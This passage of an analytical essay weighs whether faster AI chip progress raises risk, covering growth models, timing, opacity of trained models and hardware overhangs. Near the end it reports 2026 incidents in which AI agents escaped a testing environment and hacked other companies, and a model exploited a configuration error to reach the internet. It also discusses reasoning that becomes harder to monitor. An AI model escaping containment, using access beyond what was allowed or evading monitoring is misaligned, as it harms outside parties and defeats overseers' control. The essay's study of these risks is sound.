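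Their starting point is that each level of technology carries some yearly risk. The total is then:

**total risk = sum over technology levels of (yearly risk at that level × years spent there)**

The chance of surviving is e^(−total risk). Suppose a certain level of technology carries a risk of 1 per cent a year, and humanity takes 20 years to get past it. The total risk is 0.2, so the chance of survival is 82 per cent. If it takes 10 years instead, the chance rises to 90 per cent. Staying at that level forever is the worst option, because even a small constant risk eventually leads to catastrophe.

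Wealth strengthens this effect. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and their future more, so a well-run society spends a larger share of its income on safety. Risk may therefore rise as dangerous technology spreads, then fall once society can afford to deal with it. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve, and faster growth makes the safer period arrive sooner.

The result depends on safety measures keeping up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in their slides for *Existential Risk and Growth*, give a counterexample in which safety measures improve on a fixed timetable, however fast technology advances:

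**yearly risk = (1 + *t*)^*k* / (1 + *t*)²**

Here *t* is time, *k* sets how fast technology advances, and the denominator is the effect of safety measures. If *k* is 0.5, the total risk over all future time is 2, and the chance of survival is about 14 per cent. If *k* is 1.5, the total risk is infinite and survival is impossible. Bostrom has a similar worry. He thinks preparation takes a certain number of years, and that faster chips bring AI closer without speeding up preparation to match.

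For step risks, Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the yearly risk proportional to the speed of development raised to a power, *ζ*. Doubling the speed halves the time spent on each step, so if nothing else changes:

**change in total risk = 2^(*ζ* − 1)**

If *ζ* is 1, speed doesn't affect the risk, because developers run the same number of dangerous experiments either way. If *ζ* is 2, perhaps because several new dangers are harder to handle at once than one at a time, doubling the speed doubles the risk. Even then, faster growth might help indirectly by making people more willing to pay for safety.

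Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that someone who cares only about survival should want faster AI under three conditions: AI is about to speed up technology in general, the danger does not grow much faster than the speed of development, and governments make good decisions about safety. They add that their result has no bearing on whether to slow particular sectors of AI development. The 2024 paper likewise concerns "sector-neutral" acceleration, in which all technology speeds up together.

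The model is therefore a stronger argument against slowing technology in general than against slowing chips. If AI soon speeds up everything else, faster chips might come close to producing the general acceleration in the model. But people have to prepare for AI before then, while faster chips still speed up AI more than other technologies. Later work also points to a best growth rate, beyond which faster growth adds risk. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), the growth rate with the lowest risk is usually positive and may well be high.

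The condition about good government is also hard to meet. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 discussion of Aschenbrenner's first version, objected that countries may build dangerous technology for fear of being conquered, no matter how rich they are. Other economic models give less support to speed. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) finds that a typical person would want to spend heavily on reducing extinction risk, and in some cases would prefer not to develop transformative AI at all.

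### People alive today

Most of this reasoning takes what Bostrom calls the impersonal perspective, which counts everyone equally, including people who may never be born. On that view, if civilisation could last a million years, a ten-year delay gives up only one part in 100,000 of its future, so the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.001 percentage points.

The person-affecting perspective counts only people who are alive now or who will exist regardless of what anyone decides. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might find cures for most of what kills them. With a long delay, most people alive today would die before those cures arrived.

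Bostrom's 2026 paper looks at timing only from this second perspective. He takes the average person to have 40 years left. If medicine kept everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence immediately, rather than never, therefore raises life expectancy if:

**(1 − risk of death from AI) × 1,400 > 40**

This holds as long as the risk is below about 97 per cent. The threshold depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent.

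The choice between now and never leaves out the option of waiting for AI to become safer. When Bostrom includes it, the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the risk starts very high and falls slowly. The best delay is longer if people care less about years in the distant future, or if they value their first extra decades more than their thousandth year. People who are old or ill gain more from haste than the young and healthy, who have more time to wait.

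The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances and criticises Bostrom for mostly favouring it. Bostrom says that his calculations don't settle what policy should be, and in a preface to his paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he explains that he set the impersonal analysis aside. Grace pointed out in 2015 that once people have a reasonable chance of much longer lives by some other route, they have more to lose from a catastrophe, so even those who count only people alive now should become more cautious.

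The person-affecting case for speed also doesn't straightforwardly apply to chips. In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to develop AI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely. He warns that if hardware keeps improving during a pause in AI development, the pause could end in a sudden and more dangerous jump. Someone who wants to save people alive today could therefore want AI soon and still worry about fast chip progress during the pause.

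## Does cheap computation favour AI that its makers do not understand?

Cheap computation makes it easier to build AI by search and training, and these methods can produce working systems that nobody designed in detail. This is well supported, but it is less clear that faster chips would make today's AI even harder to understand, because the leading systems are already opaque and research into how they work also benefits from more computation.

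The argument goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work full-time on the dangers of advanced AI. In a chapter drafted for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) argued that the minimum researchers have to understand to build AI falls as hardware improves. He thought this a more useful question than how much hardware AI needs, and rejected the idea that there is some minimum amount. His extreme example is natural selection, which produced the human brain without any understanding, by keeping the chance mutations that worked over an enormous number of trials.

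Yudkowsky feared that researchers would build powerful AI but fail to make it safe. He could accept them failing to build it at all. More computing power helps with building AI, but he saw no obvious reason why it would help make AI safe. Bostrom makes the same argument in *Superintelligence*.

Engineers can promise that a bridge will carry 30 tons because they choose a design whose behaviour they can calculate. Someone who finds a design by trial and error knows only that it passed the trials. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a story about the US Army, which he warns may be apocryphal. Researchers trained a neural network on 100 photographs to detect camouflaged tanks, and it then classified another 100 photographs perfectly. But in the Army's own tests it did no better than chance. The photographs with tanks had all been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had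 learned to recognise the weather.

### Trading hardware for software

In *Superintelligence 27*, Grace pictures the trade-off between hardware and software as curves on a graph, with computing power on one axis and software quality on the other. Each curve joins combinations that give the same performance. For example, a hypothetical Go program might play equally well with a good algorithm on 10 chips or a poor one on 1,000. When chips get cheaper, developers can reach a given level of performance with worse software.

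Real programs behave roughly like this. According to AI Impacts' *How AI timelines are estimated* (2015), a weak Go algorithm can compete with a strong one if it has much more hardware. AI might therefore need much more or much less computing power than the brain, depending on how good the software is. *Measuring hardware overhang*, by the pseudonymous researcher hippke, found that modern chess algorithms need about a hundredth of the computation that older ones did.

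More computation can replace an insight, but it may take a very large amount, and the multiple required can rise as systems grow. In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues described earlier, a developer without the transformer needed 26 times as much compute at a small scale, and an estimated 352 times as much at the scale of notable models in 2023. If chip performance per dollar improved by 49 per cent a year, it would take about 8 years to make up for the first factor and 15 years for the second.

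These comparisons measure how efficient the software is, not how well people understand it. An LSTM is less efficient than a transformer but no easier to interpret. Deep Blue relied on brute-force search, but it evaluated positions with a formula that its designers had largely written, so they could trace why it chose one move over another. A neural network that evaluates positions may need far less search, but nobody wrote its rules. A system that uses more computation and less efficient software can therefore be easier to understand.

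Chess also offers some evidence for Yudkowsky's view. hippke found that neural-network programs adapt less well to slow hardware than classical ones. If this holds outside chess, fast chips especially help programs that learn their own rules.

### Re-running evolution

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, estimated how much computation it would take to replace insight altogether by simulating the evolution of nervous systems. They started with 10¹⁹ insects, each with about 100,000 neurons, which makes 10²⁴ neurons alive at any time. They multiplied this by ten to allow for other animals.

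A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP for each second of simulated time, and a realistic electrical model takes about 1.2 million. More detailed models can take thousands of times as much again, while models that treat groups of neurons together can take less than the simple one. To simulate a billion years of evolution in a single year, Shulman and Bostrom calculated that a computer would need a speed of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s. (The inputs they list seem to give a lower end nearer 10³⁴.)

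A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so their range is 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP in total. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made a similar estimate in her 2020 report on when transformative AI might arrive. Her "evolution anchor", the largest of several benchmarks in the report, was about 10⁴¹ FLOP. That is about 200 trillion times the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to train Grok 4. If spending stayed the same and performance per dollar grew by 49 per cent a year, it would take more than 80 years for a training run to reach the evolution anchor.

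An engineer could avoid much of evolution's waste. Natural selection also works on immune systems and digestion, keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and often penalises larger brains because they use more energy. A programmer could select for intelligence alone and set tests of gradually increasing difficulty. Shulman and Bostrom say that the savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that they have no good basis for choosing between these figures. The choice makes an enormous difference:

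| Saving compared with natural selection | Low estimate (FLOP) | High estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 × 10³⁸ | 3 × 10⁵¹ |
| 5 orders of magnitude | 3 × 10³³ | 3 × 10⁴⁶ |
| 10 orders of magnitude | 3 × 10²⁸ | 3 × 10⁴¹ |
| 25 orders of magnitude | 3 × 10¹³ | 3 × 10²⁶ |

With the largest saving, even the high estimate is smaller than Grok 4's training run, and an H100 could perform the computation in the low estimate in a fraction of a second. With no saving, neither is close to affordable. The table also leaves out the computation needed to simulate bodies and surroundings. Shulman and Bostrom expect that a simple artificial environment would be enough, and perhaps better than a realistic one, but nobody has shown this for general intelligence.

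Another problem with treating evolution as proof that brute force works is that our existence doesn't show that evolution would succeed again with the same number of trials. Even if intelligent life evolved on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, anyone wondering about the odds would have to live on a planet where it did. Shulman and Bostrom find that how much this matters depends on unsettled questions about how to reason from one's own existence. They think evolution still makes human-level AI somewhat more plausible, partly because the record of life on Earth rules out many of the ways intelligence could have been very hard to evolve.

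Yudkowsky's extreme case shows that intelligence can arise without a designer, but it is little help in predicting what cheaper chips will make possible in the next decade or two.

### Trained rather than designed

Deep learning is somewhere between evolution and ordinary engineering. Developers choose the network's design, the training data and the measure of success, but not the individual weights. A model can have hundreds of billions of weights, and nobody can tell what it will do by reading them.

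Training needs far less trial and error than evolution, however, because it relies on a mathematical insight. Backpropagation calculates how to adjust all the weights at once, whereas testing a random mutation shows only whether that mutation helped.

Developers needed many other ideas too. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* traces some of them through successive families of language models. The GPT models adopted sparse attention, which compares each token with only some of the earlier ones. Meta's LLaMA models moved to grouped-query attention, which reduces how much data a model keeps in memory while it runs. DeepSeek, which had limited access to hardware, developed methods that used its chips more efficiently. Its shortage of computation seems to have encouraged new ideas, as Grace's curves would suggest.

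But these ideas are about training and running a network cheaply. An engineer can know why grouped-query attention saves memory and still not know how the finished model decides what to write. Deep learning therefore contradicts a crude version of Yudkowsky's claim, in which computation alone is enough, but supports a narrower one, that developers can learn how to build capable models without learning nearly as much about what goes on inside them. In 2006, Yudkowsky warned of researchers building AI by piling up working algorithms, with no deep understanding of how the whole system worked.

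He did not expect most of the progress to come from hardware, though. He doubted that a thousand times as much hardware would produce anything like a thousand times as much intelligence, and he compared early neural network enthusiasts to alchemists. The scaling laws described earlier support his doubt about proportional returns, but he underestimated how capable neural networks could become.

Slower chip progress would not necessarily lead to AI that people understand better now. AlexNet already had about 60 million weights in 2012, far too many for anyone to read. If chips stopped improving tomorrow, developers would probably go on training neural networks of roughly today's size, because they know of no transparent method that works as well. Cheap computation probably had its largest effect on understanding when it made deep learning practical. Faster chips still allow larger models with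 abilities that are harder to check, but this effect is likely to be smaller. Slower progress would mainly help by giving people more time to study each generation of models.

### Brain emulation

Some uses of brute force might even make AI easier to control. Tomasik gives the example of brain emulation, scanning a brain in fine detail and simulating it on a computer. He also suggests that artificially evolved minds might resemble human minds more than AI built on purely mathematical principles would.

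Emulating a human brain might take no more computation than large data centres can already provide. Based on the computation per neuron given above, simulating a brain's 10¹¹ neurons in real time would take about a tenth of an H100 with the simplest model, 120 H100s with the realistic electrical model, and between 120,000 and 1.2 million with the more detailed ones. These figures assume that chips run at peak speed and ignore the time needed to move data between them. The main obstacle today is that nobody can scan a human brain in enough detail or turn the scan into a working simulation, and faster chips do little to solve either problem.

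Bostrom finds weaknesses in the argument that an emulation would be safer than other AI. People know how human minds behave, but they would know less about a modified emulation. An emulation might inherit human values, but copying those values accurately could take a more detailed scan than copying useful skills. Humans are also not always kind, so even a perfect copy might be a poor choice for a very powerful mind.

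The route to emulation could also be risky. Bostrom worries that researchers would learn enough from brain scans to build "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without reproducing a particular person's mind. Yudkowsky compares emulating and then improving a brain to building an airliner by inflating a bird. He thinks other AI would probably come before emulation, because the necessary scanning technology would bring far better knowledge of the brain and more computing power than AI needs.

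Bostrom expects that if emulation came first, it would probably make the first transition to machine intelligence less dangerous. But the emulations might then build another kind of AI, so people would face a second transition, and he finds the overall effect unclear. Tomasik is right that using more computation doesn't always make a system harder to control. Emulation is still a weak defence of faster chips, because AI companies are using their extra computation for neural networks.

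### Using computation to understand AI

A better reply to Yudkowsky is that safety research now needs a lot of computation. In the 2006 chapter he wrote that he did not expect the "good guys" to need the supercomputers of their day, because making AI safe was not a problem for brute force. That prediction has held up poorly, since researchers now test models on thousands of tasks, train them to refuse dangerous requests, and build deliberately flawed models to see whether their tests can find the flaws.

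Interpretability research, which tries to work out what a network's internal calculations represent, can also take a lot of compute. One common method trains a second network to break the first one's internal activity into simpler patterns, some of which people can recognise. Google DeepMind reported in 2024 that training Gemma Scope, a collection of these second networks for its Gemma 2 models, took about 15 per cent as much compute as training the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. Cheaper chips make such work affordable for universities and small research groups.

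Extra computation at run time can also leave useful evidence, because a person or another AI model can read the steps that a reasoning model writes out and look for signs of cheating or harmful plans. But the written steps need not match the calculation that produced the answer. Reinforcement learning can make this problem worse if it rewards correct answers regardless of whether the reasoning is readable. In 2026 OpenAI said that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become harder to monitor. This is a warning that monitoring may get harder as models improve, but it doesn't show that computation was the cause, because a new model also comes with new training methods.

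However, Anthropic's 2026 work on automated alignment researchers suggests that cheap computation could also help make AI safe. These are AI agents that do safety research, so a company with more chips can run more of them. If they work well, computation could replace some human effort in safety work as well as in making AI capable. They are likely to be most useful when a program can reliably score the results. When people have to judge whether a safety argument is sound, more agents may just produce more arguments to check, and the agents may share the faults they are supposed to find.

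Whether cheaper chips help on balance depends on whether they speed up safety research more than AI capabilities research. On the earlier estimate, doubling the rate of chip improvement would speed up AI progress by about 15 per cent. Safety research would then have to speed up by about as much to be as far along as it would otherwise have been when a given level of AI arrived. That is possible for safety work limited by experiments, but less likely for work limited by a shortage of new ideas or trained people.

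The answer also depends on how companies divide their chips. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligence. The following year *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team never received that much. Cheaper computation makes such promises cheaper to keep, but it also makes competing uses of the same chips more productive.

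## Does more hardware make for a more sudden jump in capability?

More hardware can make a jump in AI capability more sudden, but mainly when it builds up before developers are able or allowed to use it well. Bostrom's argument about suddenness depends on this kind of surplus, which he and others call a hardware overhang. In an overhang, there is more computing power than a new AI system needs, so its developer can immediately scale the system up or copy it.

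People use the term "overhang" for several situations. In a missing-idea overhang, chips have been good enough for years but nobody has found the right algorithm. A copying overhang appears when a developer finishes training a model and can use the training cluster to run copies of it. A pause overhang builds up if a government or company stops AI development while chips keep improving. In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, Zach Stein-Perlman suggests measuring an overhang by how many orders of magnitude of training compute leading developers could quickly add if they wanted to and were allowed to.

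### Waiting for an idea

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) makes the main argument about missing ideas. It responds to forecasts like Moravec's, in which human-level AI arrives within a couple of decades of chips matching the brain, then improves itself until it far exceeds human ability.

The step from chips to AI is weak, because having fast hardware doesn't mean knowing how to program a mind. Sandberg (2010) wrote in *Why early singularities are softer* that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science 20-fold, without an equally radical improvement in machine intelligence. He suspected that some of the missing work has to be done in sequence. If each experiment depends on the results of the last one, 10,000 researchers probably can't do in a year what 1,000 could do in ten.

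If hardware is what holds AI back, AI arrives early, when the first system still takes nearly all the computing power its developer can afford, as in the earlier comparison of time and overhang. The developer can't run a second copy until it gets more chips, so at first AI's total output grows about as fast as the supply of chips.

If software is what holds AI back, AI arrives late and abruptly, because whoever finally finds the algorithm can immediately run many copies, or a larger or faster version. The size of the overhang depends on how late the idea is and how fast chips improve:

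**copies for the price of one = (1 + yearly improvement in price-performance)^(years of delay)**

In this scenario, faster chip progress directly makes the jump larger. If chips improve by 32 per cent a year and an idea comes ten years late, its discoverer gets 16 copies for what one would have cost ten years earlier. At 49 per cent a year, the discoverer gets 54. If the idea is 20 years late, the figures are about 260 and 2,900.

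Sandberg thought a late and sudden arrival would be dangerous, because most societies would be unprepared and the first developer would have strong reasons to neglect safety. He mentioned deliberately slowing Moore's law as a possible precaution, though he doubted that anyone would want to. He also suggested trying to solve the software problems early, or speeding up work on brain emulation in the hope that hardware would be its limiting factor. But slow progress in neuroscience could delay emulation while chips improved, which would create the same overhang.

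He also wrote that it is hard to argue coherently that human-level AI will arrive both late and smoothly. This seems too strong. If human-level AI needs a hundred modest software improvements, each one lets developers use their chips slightly better, and the last one releases only a small part of the overhang. The first working version may also be very inefficient. AI Impacts' *Effect of marginal hardware on artificial general intelligence* (2017) contrasts a first system whose hardware costs a thousand times as much as a human worker with one whose hardware costs far less than a human worker. Only the cheaper system could quickly become much more capable by using more hardware, and that also depends on how well its performance scales.

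Computer chess had a large overhang but no sudden jump. To measure the overhang, hippke limited how many positions a modern program, Stockfish 8, could examine, and simulated 10,000 games against slower versions of itself and against older programs. Stockfish reached Kasparov's level at 68 million instructions a second. An ordinary 486 computer from 1994 could do 70 million, whereas IBM's Deep Blue used 480 special chess chips to beat Kasparov in 1997. hippke put the overhang at two to three orders of magnitude, or just over ten years of hardware progress. Based on the relationship Thompson and colleagues found between computing power and playing strength, that overhang corresponds to roughly 480 to 730 Elo points.

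The measurement somewhat favors Stockfish, because hippke didn't run it on a real 486 and gave it a gigabyte of memory, which almost no 486 had. But these differences are unlikely to account for a factor of a hundred. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* proposes a fuller test that would run a 1995 championship program and a recent one on both old and new hardware.

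Chess ratings nevertheless rose in almost a straight line, because programmers found the better algorithms gradually over about two decades. The 1997 overhang appears only when a 1997 computer runs a program that nobody could have written then. One reader of hippke's post pointed out that any field in which algorithms improve has had an overhang in this sense. Such an overhang causes a jump in capability only if much of the algorithmic improvement comes at once.

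Deep learning has had few improvements like that. The transformer was one of the largest, and most of its advantage appeared only as developers scaled up training over the following years. Larger training runs have also brought fairly steady gains, which makes AI look more limited by hardware than it did to Shulman and Sandberg in 2010.

If researchers did find one decisive idea, however, they could now run it on far more hardware. The world's 15 million H100-equivalents can do about 1.5 × 10²² operations a second at peak. That equals the computing power of 150 million human brains on Moravec's estimate, or 150,000 on Bostrom's upper bound. Nobody knows whether any algorithm could use chips as efficiently as the brain uses neurons, but if one exists, much of the hardware needed to exploit it is already in place.

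### From training to copies

A copying overhang needs no missing idea. It exists because training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it.

Consider a hypothetical model with 500 billion active parameters, the ones it uses for each token. (Many models use only some of their parameters at a time.) Its developer trains it for 100 days with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about as much as Grok 4 took, so the cluster does 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day. Running the model takes about two FLOP per active parameter for each token, or 10¹² in all. If the cluster works as efficiently as it did in training, it can produce:

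**5 × 10²⁴ ÷ 10¹² = 5 × 10¹² tokens a day**

To compare this with human work, suppose a person thinks 150 words a minute. In an eight-hour day that comes to 72,000 words, or roughly 100,000 tokens. By this measure, the cluster does as much thinking each day as 50 million people do in a working day.

In practice it would do much less. Chips generate text less efficiently than they train models, long texts take extra computation, and many of the tokens go to failed attempts, checking and needless detail.

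| Assumption, added to those above it | Human working days per day |
|---|---|
| Same efficiency as in training | 50 million |
| Chips reach 10 per cent of peak speed instead of 40 | 12.5 million |
| Long texts double the computation per token | 6.3 million |
| Only one token in ten is useful | 0.6 million |

The last row is a guess and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. It is close to the starting point in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, which imagines 30,000 AIs that match top human experts and think 30 times as fast, equal to 900,000 people thinking at normal speed. But token counts measure only the quantity of work. If the model can't do a certain kind of research, half a million days of its work may achieve less than one day of a good scientist's work.

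The copying overhang also grows as training runs get larger. If developers increase parameters and training text equally, 100 times the compute produces a model ten times as large, and the training cluster can then run ten times as many copies. Overtraining small models has a similar effect, because a model with a fifth of the parameters and the same training budget can produce five times as many tokens a day.

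Even so, a new model's copies are less of a shock than they look in the table. Training this model in 100 days at 40 per cent of peak speed would take about 146,000 H100s, less than a tenth of the capacity OpenAI used at the end of 2025. Most copies of the new model would run on chips that had been running the previous one. Reinforcement learning already requires huge numbers of attempts during training, so the developer will have run many copies before release. The developer will probably also want the training cluster back for experiments or the next model.

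The size of the jump therefore depends mostly on how much better the new model is than the old one. If both need a person to correct them every hour, replacing one with the other changes little. If the new model is the first that can do AI research without supervision, the developer could gain the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of researchers within days. Training hardware makes such a jump possible, but only if the new model is much better than the last.

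### Building AI sooner to avoid an overhang

Most people who worry about overhangs see them as a reason to be wary of faster chips, but in February 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, used the idea to argue for developing AI sooner. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to adapt, and that a slower takeoff is easier to make safe. Altman added, as quoted in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, that human-level AI is more likely to lead to a slow takeoff if it arrives early, because there would be "less of a compute overhang". He also thought developers would find it easier to coordinate if AI came soon.

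The reasoning resembles Shulman and Sandberg's. If AI arrives while chips are expensive, the first powerful systems will need so much hardware that nobody can suddenly run millions of them. After a ten-year wait, chips would be much cheaper, and a small group might be able to run a dangerous system on a small cluster.

Readers in the same discussion questioned what Altman meant by overhang. One pointed out that if very powerful AI came within a few years, developers would not yet have reached their spending limits, so they could still scale it up a great deal. This objection was fair in 2023, since at the usual fivefold growth a year, the compute in the largest training runs grew about 25-fold over the next two years.

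The same reader distinguished between working on AI for ten years and stopping for ten years before building it quickly. A surplus of computing power builds up if developers stop, but little does if they keep working and use better chips as they arrive. Altman's argument is strongest against a complete stop and much weaker against developing AI more slowly and carefully.

It also assumes that time during the takeoff is worth more than the time given up before it. Bostrom's view of when safety research goes fastest supports this, but the amounts of time matter too. Bringing AI forward by three years to lengthen the takeoff by three months would be worthwhile only if each month gained were worth more than 12 times as much as each month lost.

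Altman's plans soon appeared to conflict with his argument. In early 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that he was talking to the United Arab Emirates and other investors about raising up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips. The journalist Garrison Lovely argued in *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy*, published in Obsolete, that making more chips would enlarge the overhang Altman claimed to fear. Lovely didn't expect Altman to raise the full sum, but calculated that even 1 per cent of it would nearly double the world's yearly spending on chip-making equipment. Lovely later wrote in a comment on the LessWrong copy of the essay that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in compute deals in 2025.

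Altman could answer that a company that uses chips as soon as it buys them leaves no surplus. This answer works fairly well when the chips come from existing factories, because others might otherwise have stockpiled them or used them less intensively. It is weaker for new factories, which would produce chips for many years and so increase the supply available to whoever makes the next breakthrough. Lovely's objection is therefore sound when applied to the plan for more chip production.

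Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) reject the argument more completely in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think intelligence probably has thresholds. The change from chimpanzee-level to human-level intelligence was gradual from one generation to the next, yet it was too fast for other animals to adapt in any useful way. An AI that at first needed a large share of the world's computers might similarly be just clever enough to find much better algorithms and chip designs, and thousands of faster AIs could soon follow.

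They see a lot of room for such improvements, because a data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb. They also mention the copying overhang, which early development doesn't remove. They doubt that people would learn to make AI safe by facing ever more capable systems as quickly as possible. They see Altman's later rush to build computing hardware as evidence that his argument was only an excuse.

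The analogy with human evolution doesn't show how large any threshold would be for AI, and developers have trained many generations of models without crossing one that led to runaway progress. But Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a more specific way runaway progress could happen. Once AI systems can do all the work of AI research, they might find better designs, training methods and data, and use these to build even better AI researchers, all on existing chips. This is a version of Shulman and Sandberg's software-limited case in which the AI finds the missing ideas itself.

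One objection is that AI research needs experiments, which need compute. A million automated researchers sharing a fixed number of chips would spend much of their time waiting for results. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that there is a good chance compute wouldn't slow the process much until its late stages. This is uncertain because some of the largest known improvements show their full value only in large, expensive runs.

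If the objection is right, more hardware would make a software explosion faster, because the automated researchers could run more experiments. If Forethought is right, chips matter less for whether the explosion happens, but they still determine how many copies of the resulting AI can run. After the same thousandfold improvement in software, a world with ten times as many chips could run ten times as many copies. Thresholds therefore weaken Altman's argument for haste, but they don't make extra hardware safer.

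### Is there an overhang now?

Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, chip makers had a lot of capacity that AI wasn't using. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, they were making close to 100 million GPUs a year, mostly for video games, and their factories could easily switch to new designs. When demand for AI took off, they switched production to AI chips. The surplus sped up AI's growth, but that growth was still spread over several years because companies had to order chips, build data centres and raise money.

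The shortage of 2026 left few spare chips for a new system to take over, but a developer at the frontier could still take chips from other users. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. (According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), this kind of estimate counts rented chips as well as the ones a developer owns.)

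Suppose OpenAI built a system so valuable that the company could outbid every other user for computing capacity. It could then increase its compute by a factor of 7 to 10, as much as the compute used in the largest training runs usually grows in 14 to 17 months. Other chip owners would refuse to sell some of that capacity, and existing contracts would delay the rest, but rivals do sometimes rent capacity to each other. Epoch AI reports that SpaceX now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. Epoch also expects OpenAI to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025.

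Beyond that, a developer would have to wait for new chips and buildings. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the time needed to build it. Simple extrapolation would give OpenAI a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this until about 2035. Slow construction limits how far a developer could scale up a sudden breakthrough in the first months.

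Full use of chips rules out a stock of idle ones, but it is weaker evidence against a missing-idea overhang because it doesn't show how much more the chips could do with better software. Deep Blue kept its special chips busy, yet a better program could have done the same work on a desktop computer. Someone who found a much more efficient method today could stop running older models and use the same chips for the new one.

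### What happens when development pauses?

Bostrom warns that hardware would keep improving during a pause in AI development, and this is a common objection to pausing. If larger training runs were banned for five years, developers could use five years of chip improvements as soon as the ban ended, and safety researchers would have had no time to study the intermediate systems.

In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Jeffrey Heninger examined several hundred graphs of technological progress, from a database with 135 entries and a set of 21 case studies. He looked for cases where something external interrupted a technology, its inputs kept improving, and progress then caught up with the old trend. He found no good examples.

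The closest case was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 when the Second World War diverted industry to other work. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers couldn't easily get them until after 1958. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and speeds rose very quickly for two years, though they didn't quite reach the old trend before progress stopped again. Few people spent much money on the record, so the surplus may have lasted longer than it would in a more important industry.

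In the LessWrong discussion of the search, Heninger considered the US navy between the world wars as another possible case, but other great powers' navies didn't show the same pattern. A navy's size also depends heavily on how much its government wants to spend.

Heninger excluded optical cables because the interruption in their progress was technical. Engineers needed three new methods to work together before they could build the next generation, and then capacity rose rapidly until it caught up with its earlier trend. This isn't evidence about pauses, but it fits the pattern Shulman and Sandberg expected when an idea is missing. Because capacity only returned to its earlier trend, the case doesn't suggest that technologies usually jump far beyond their trends.

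Heninger suggests several reasons why pause overhangs are rare. Governments find it easier to pass restrictions than to remove them, and often replace a temporary ban with permanent rules. For example, scientists halted experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different organisms) in 1974, and faced strict guidelines when they resumed. A ban can also scare away investors and skilled workers. An AI ban would reduce demand for AI chips, so chip makers would have less money and less reason to improve them.

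However, historical cases may be a poor guide to AI. A reader of AI Impacts replied that many technologies are limited by research into the technology itself, whereas AI may be limited by compute, which would keep getting cheaper. The reply is reasonable, but it depends on chip progress continuing even after chipmakers lost their largest customers.

The size of a pause overhang depends a great deal on what those customers do. If chips improved by 49 per cent a year during a five-year ban, and developers then spent as much on training as they did before, they could use about 7.3 times as much compute. The largest training runs normally grow that much in 15 months, so each year of the pause would add about three months of growth to the overhang. If the world's AI computing capacity instead kept growing 3.3-fold a year, and developers could use the same share of it for training, each year would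 add about nine months. Better algorithms would increase both figures if research continued on a smaller scale.

Developers might not be able to use the whole surplus at once, because they learn to manage very large training runs partly by doing slightly smaller ones. On these assumptions, a long pause that ended suddenly would carry a real risk of rapid catch-up, but developers would still reach any given level of compute later than without the pause.

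OpenAI and Anthropic provided a small test in 2026, when both paused some of their training. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed testing environment and broke into the systems of at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quoted Altman as saying that the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training* says the August pause in reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models lasted two weeks. Heath's *Will Anthropic slow down?* (2026) reported that OpenAI's largest such run was still on hold on 21 August. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reported that Anthropic also stopped part of its training after incidents with its own agents.

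OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October.

Chip makers kept delivering during the pauses, but at the usual rates, two weeks add only about 5 per cent to the world's AI computing capacity and 1.5 per cent to chips' performance per dollar. Any resulting jump in capability would be far too small to detect. The pauses also covered only some companies and some kinds of training, so competitors could continue and the paused companies could keep doing other research.

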